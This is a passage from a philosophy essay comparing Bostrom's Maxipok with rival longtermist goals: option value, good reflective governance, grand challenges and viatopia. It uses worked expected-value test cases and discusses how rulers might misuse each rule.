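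Even powers that both want to survive may disagree about how to do it. A reader of the newsletter edition of *Against Maxipok* objects that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. We could try to slow AI development, or press on and hope to solve alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. The reader thinks that if we can't choose between these, most other discussion is meaningless. That goes too far, since people who aim for the best future have to make the same choice and several harder ones.

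### Keeping options open

Bostrom gives another reason to put survival first, one that applies even if we have no idea what the best future would be like. He argues that our present understanding of value may be badly confused. If it is, we should preserve and ideally improve our ability to recognize what is valuable and steer towards it. That requires preventing existential catastrophe. The benefit of being able to decide later, with better information, is called option value.

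The value of keeping options open depends on how well people will use them. Suppose two moral theories are equally likely to be right, and a future built on the wrong one is worthless. If people commit to one theory today, they have a 50% chance of the best future. If they wait, and later generations have a 90% chance of choosing correctly, waiting is better unless it adds more than about a 44% risk of extinction. If later generations have only a 55% chance, waiting is worse once the added risk exceeds about 9%.

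Bostrom recognizes this. He wants humanity to reach a state with much sounder judgment, a greater ability to solve global coordination problems, and more technology and resources, without corrupting its values. In the example, he could count better judgment as reducing existential risk, because the wrong choice leads to a worthless future. If the wrong choice instead led to a future worth 0.4, both choices would lead to OK outcomes. Committing today would then be worth 0.7 on average, and waiting 0.94. But if waiting added even a 1% risk of extinction, someone following Maxipok would commit today, even though waiting would still be worth more, at 0.93.

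The option value argument for survival can therefore also count against Maxipok. The strong world government makes people safer by locking in authoritarian control and reducing cultural and moral diversity, and someone who wants to keep options open would want to avoid both.

### Good reflective governance

Cotton-Barratt roughly accepts Dichotomy but rejects strong Maxipok, because he thinks avoiding catastrophe in the foreseeable future is necessary but not sufficient for a great future. He therefore adds another goal, good reflective governance. A society has this when its ways of reflecting and its starting values are good enough that it will eventually reach something great. The idea resembles the "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what the best society would be. But Cotton-Barratt sees no need for a separate period, since people might keep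 reflecting into the deep future as new questions arise.

He doesn't think anyone should try to set up such a system yet, because nobody knows everything it would need. He worries more about leaving something out than about including too much, since people who reflect well can discard an unneeded value but may never recover a missing one. He allows that some ingredients might distort an otherwise good process. For now, he recommends encouraging truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action across society.

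Cotton-Barratt also lists AI tools that could help. One would learn a person's preferences and negotiate for them, which would let people make many more agreements. Another would be a trustworthy witness that could confirm, without revealing someone's secrets, that they were keeping a promise. He would rather have tools that make many people wiser and better at cooperating than a single system that takes control. Even if eight billion people can't reach a grand bargain, he thinks one among 100,000 people would be better than one among 100.

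This goal corrects Maxipok's main omission, at least if careful reflection reliably leads to good futures. It is harder to use when it competes with Maxipok. A foundation can try to estimate how many lives a vaccine stockpile would save, but it has no obvious way to compare that benefit with the benefit of a slightly more truthful public debate.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists should instead work on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the design of institutions for the transition to a world with AGI. Existential risks also qualify. In their account, fear of nuclear winter led people to think about extinction in general, Bostrom extended that concern to other existential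 catastrophes, and grand challenges extend it further.

The threshold is quite low. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival, an event qualifies when decisions about it could change that chance by 0.08 percentage points. This is the combined effect of everyone's decisions about the event, so a single donor would normally contribute only a tiny part of it.

A percentage of expected value is also a strange measure if very bad futures are possible. Suppose good futures contribute 0.5 to the expected value and hellish ones contribute −0.499. The total is then 0.001, and an event would qualify if it changed the value of the future by a millionth of the best future's value. If good and bad cancelled exactly, any change would qualify. A fixed fraction of the best future's value would avoid this problem.

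The bigger limitation is that the definition identifies topics but not what to do about them. MacAskill and Assadi address this by adding the principle of avoiding negative lock-in events and improving any lock-ins that do occur. This is good advice when only one lock-in is a threat. In the world government case, however, both extinction and permanent authoritarian control are lock-ins to avoid, so people have to estimate how likely and how bad each would be before choosing.

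### Viatopia

MacAskill proposed his own goal, viatopia, two weeks before *Against Maxipok* appeared. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a temporary stage at which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will be. MacAskill compares it to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. Another is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different ideals and anyone may leave.

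MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it. Later generations have usually been appalled by their designs. People who follow Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering" solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill respects that method but thinks it won't be enough when superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, brings many huge problems at once.

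John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge and very low levels of catastrophic risk. A viatopia would also need ways to help better arguments win and to prevent anyone from closing off options too early.

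A footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter edition of the essay, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. It defines the best feasible outcome as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. MacAskill estimates that our society's expected value is below a tenth of the best feasible outcome's, so we are far from a viatopia.

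Under the exact definition, a society with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome would oddly be a viatopia, while a perfectly safe society worth 40% as much as that outcome would not. The benchmark may also be too low. If fewer than one future in 10,000 is near-best, the outcome at the 99.99th percentile is not near-best. Anyone who maximized the probability of reaching a viatopia would also face the same threshold problem as someone following Maxipok, because they would count a rise in expected value from 49% to 51% but ignore one from 51% to 95%.

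One reader of the newsletter edition objects to its use of "we", arguing that if we were able to have a productive discussion about where to go, we would have had it already. This objection applies to any goal of this kind. In response to a related worry, MacAskill cites Eric Drexler's argument that AI could create such abundance that nearly everyone would gain far more by making sure it happens than by fighting for a larger share. *Viatopia and Buy-In* adds that most people are satisficers, content once they have met their main needs, so winning their support should not be difficult.

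If this is right, Maxipok loses much of its advantage in coordination. But the people who compete to control countries and companies are probably not typical satisficers. A contented public might also accept a mediocre future and see no need for further reflection.

### Three test cases

The strong world government, as before, lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Now suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and governments could divide the reachable star systems now according to their power. People who would use the systems well would get 30% of them, and the other systems would produce nothing of value. If governments waited a century, better arguments would raise that share to 35%, but disputes would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 79%. Dividing now is worth 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, and waiting is worth 0.79 × 0.35 ≈ 0.28.

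In the last case, a dictatorship threatens to rule for 10,000 years. There is a 90% chance that people will eventually overthrow it and a 10% chance that it will become permanent and make the future worthless. The future is worth 0.5 without the dictatorship and 0.4 if people overthrow it, because the dictator's followers keep some of the star systems they seized. The dictatorship therefore lowers expected value from 0.5 to 0.36. The 10,000 years hardly affect these numbers, since they are 0.001% of a billion years, though they would matter enormously to the people living then.

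| Rule | Strong world government | Early division of space | Long but reversible dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxipok | Form it | Divide now | Resist it, but only because it may become permanent |
| Good reflective governance | Refuse if it would stop people from questioning its rules | Wait, unless the added danger is large | Resist it, because it could prevent reflection for 10,000 years |
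| Grand challenges | Important (4% of expected value), but calculate before choosing | Important (15%), but calculate before choosing | Important (28%), and clearly worth resisting |
| Viatopia, exact definition | No verdict, since both options are above the 50% line | No verdict, since both options are below it | Resist it, since it takes society from the line to below it |
| Viatopia, list of conditions | Unclear, since safety favors it and open options count against it | Wait | Resist it |

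Maxipok gives the worse answer in the first two cases. In the third it gives the right answer but counts only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.14, so someone following it would put too little effort into resistance. These cases are unfavorable to Maxipok because in each, something short of a catastrophe makes a large difference. For most ordinary choices, such as whether to stockpile protective equipment against pandemics, all the rules would give the same answer. Maxipok would also be right about space if waiting a century added more than about 11 percentage points of risk.

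None of Maxipok's rivals is both accurate and easy to apply. Good reflective governance points in a sensible direction each time but gives no way to tell how much danger is too much. People who work on grand challenges can get every case right, but only by doing the expected-value calculation that a rule of thumb should spare them. The exact definition of viatopia settles one case out of three. Someone following Maxipok has to estimate only the probability of an OK outcome, but Greaves observes that writers don't all define existential catastrophe the same way.

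### How people could misuse each rule

A ruler who wanted more power could exploit Maxipok by exaggerating a danger. In the world government case, someone who weighs the 5% loss of value would agree to the government only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%. Someone following Maxipok would agree if the government reduced the risk at all, so the ruler would have much less to prove. But the danger might be real. Bostrom warns that without coordination, surveillance or limits on hazardous information, we may eventually invent a technology that makes mass destruction easy and leaves no defense. The public would have trouble distinguishing an honest warning from a pretext.

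Maxipok gives people a reason to resist governments that would make their power permanent, since a permanent tyranny can be an existential catastrophe. But a government could promise that its emergency powers were temporary. People who believed this would see no existential risk in those powers, and the government could then use its time in power to make its rule permanent.

People would most likely abuse the idea of grand challenges by exaggerating their estimates. Advocates of almost any cause could claim that it affects the long-run future by 0.1%, and nobody could prove them wrong. This would waste money but is unlikely to give anyone control of the world.

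Viatopia is more dangerous in this respect. MacAskill's conditions for viatopia include enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures, and a government could use that condition to entrench itself while claiming to protect humanity's options. But he allows for the view that a future can't be near-best if someone seized power to bring it about, even for benevolent ends.

A dictator might likewise claim to be running a good reflective process, and could believe it. Cotton-Barratt advises against committing to any particular version of the process yet. This gives some protection, because a leader who insisted on making one version permanent would plainly be ignoring that advice.
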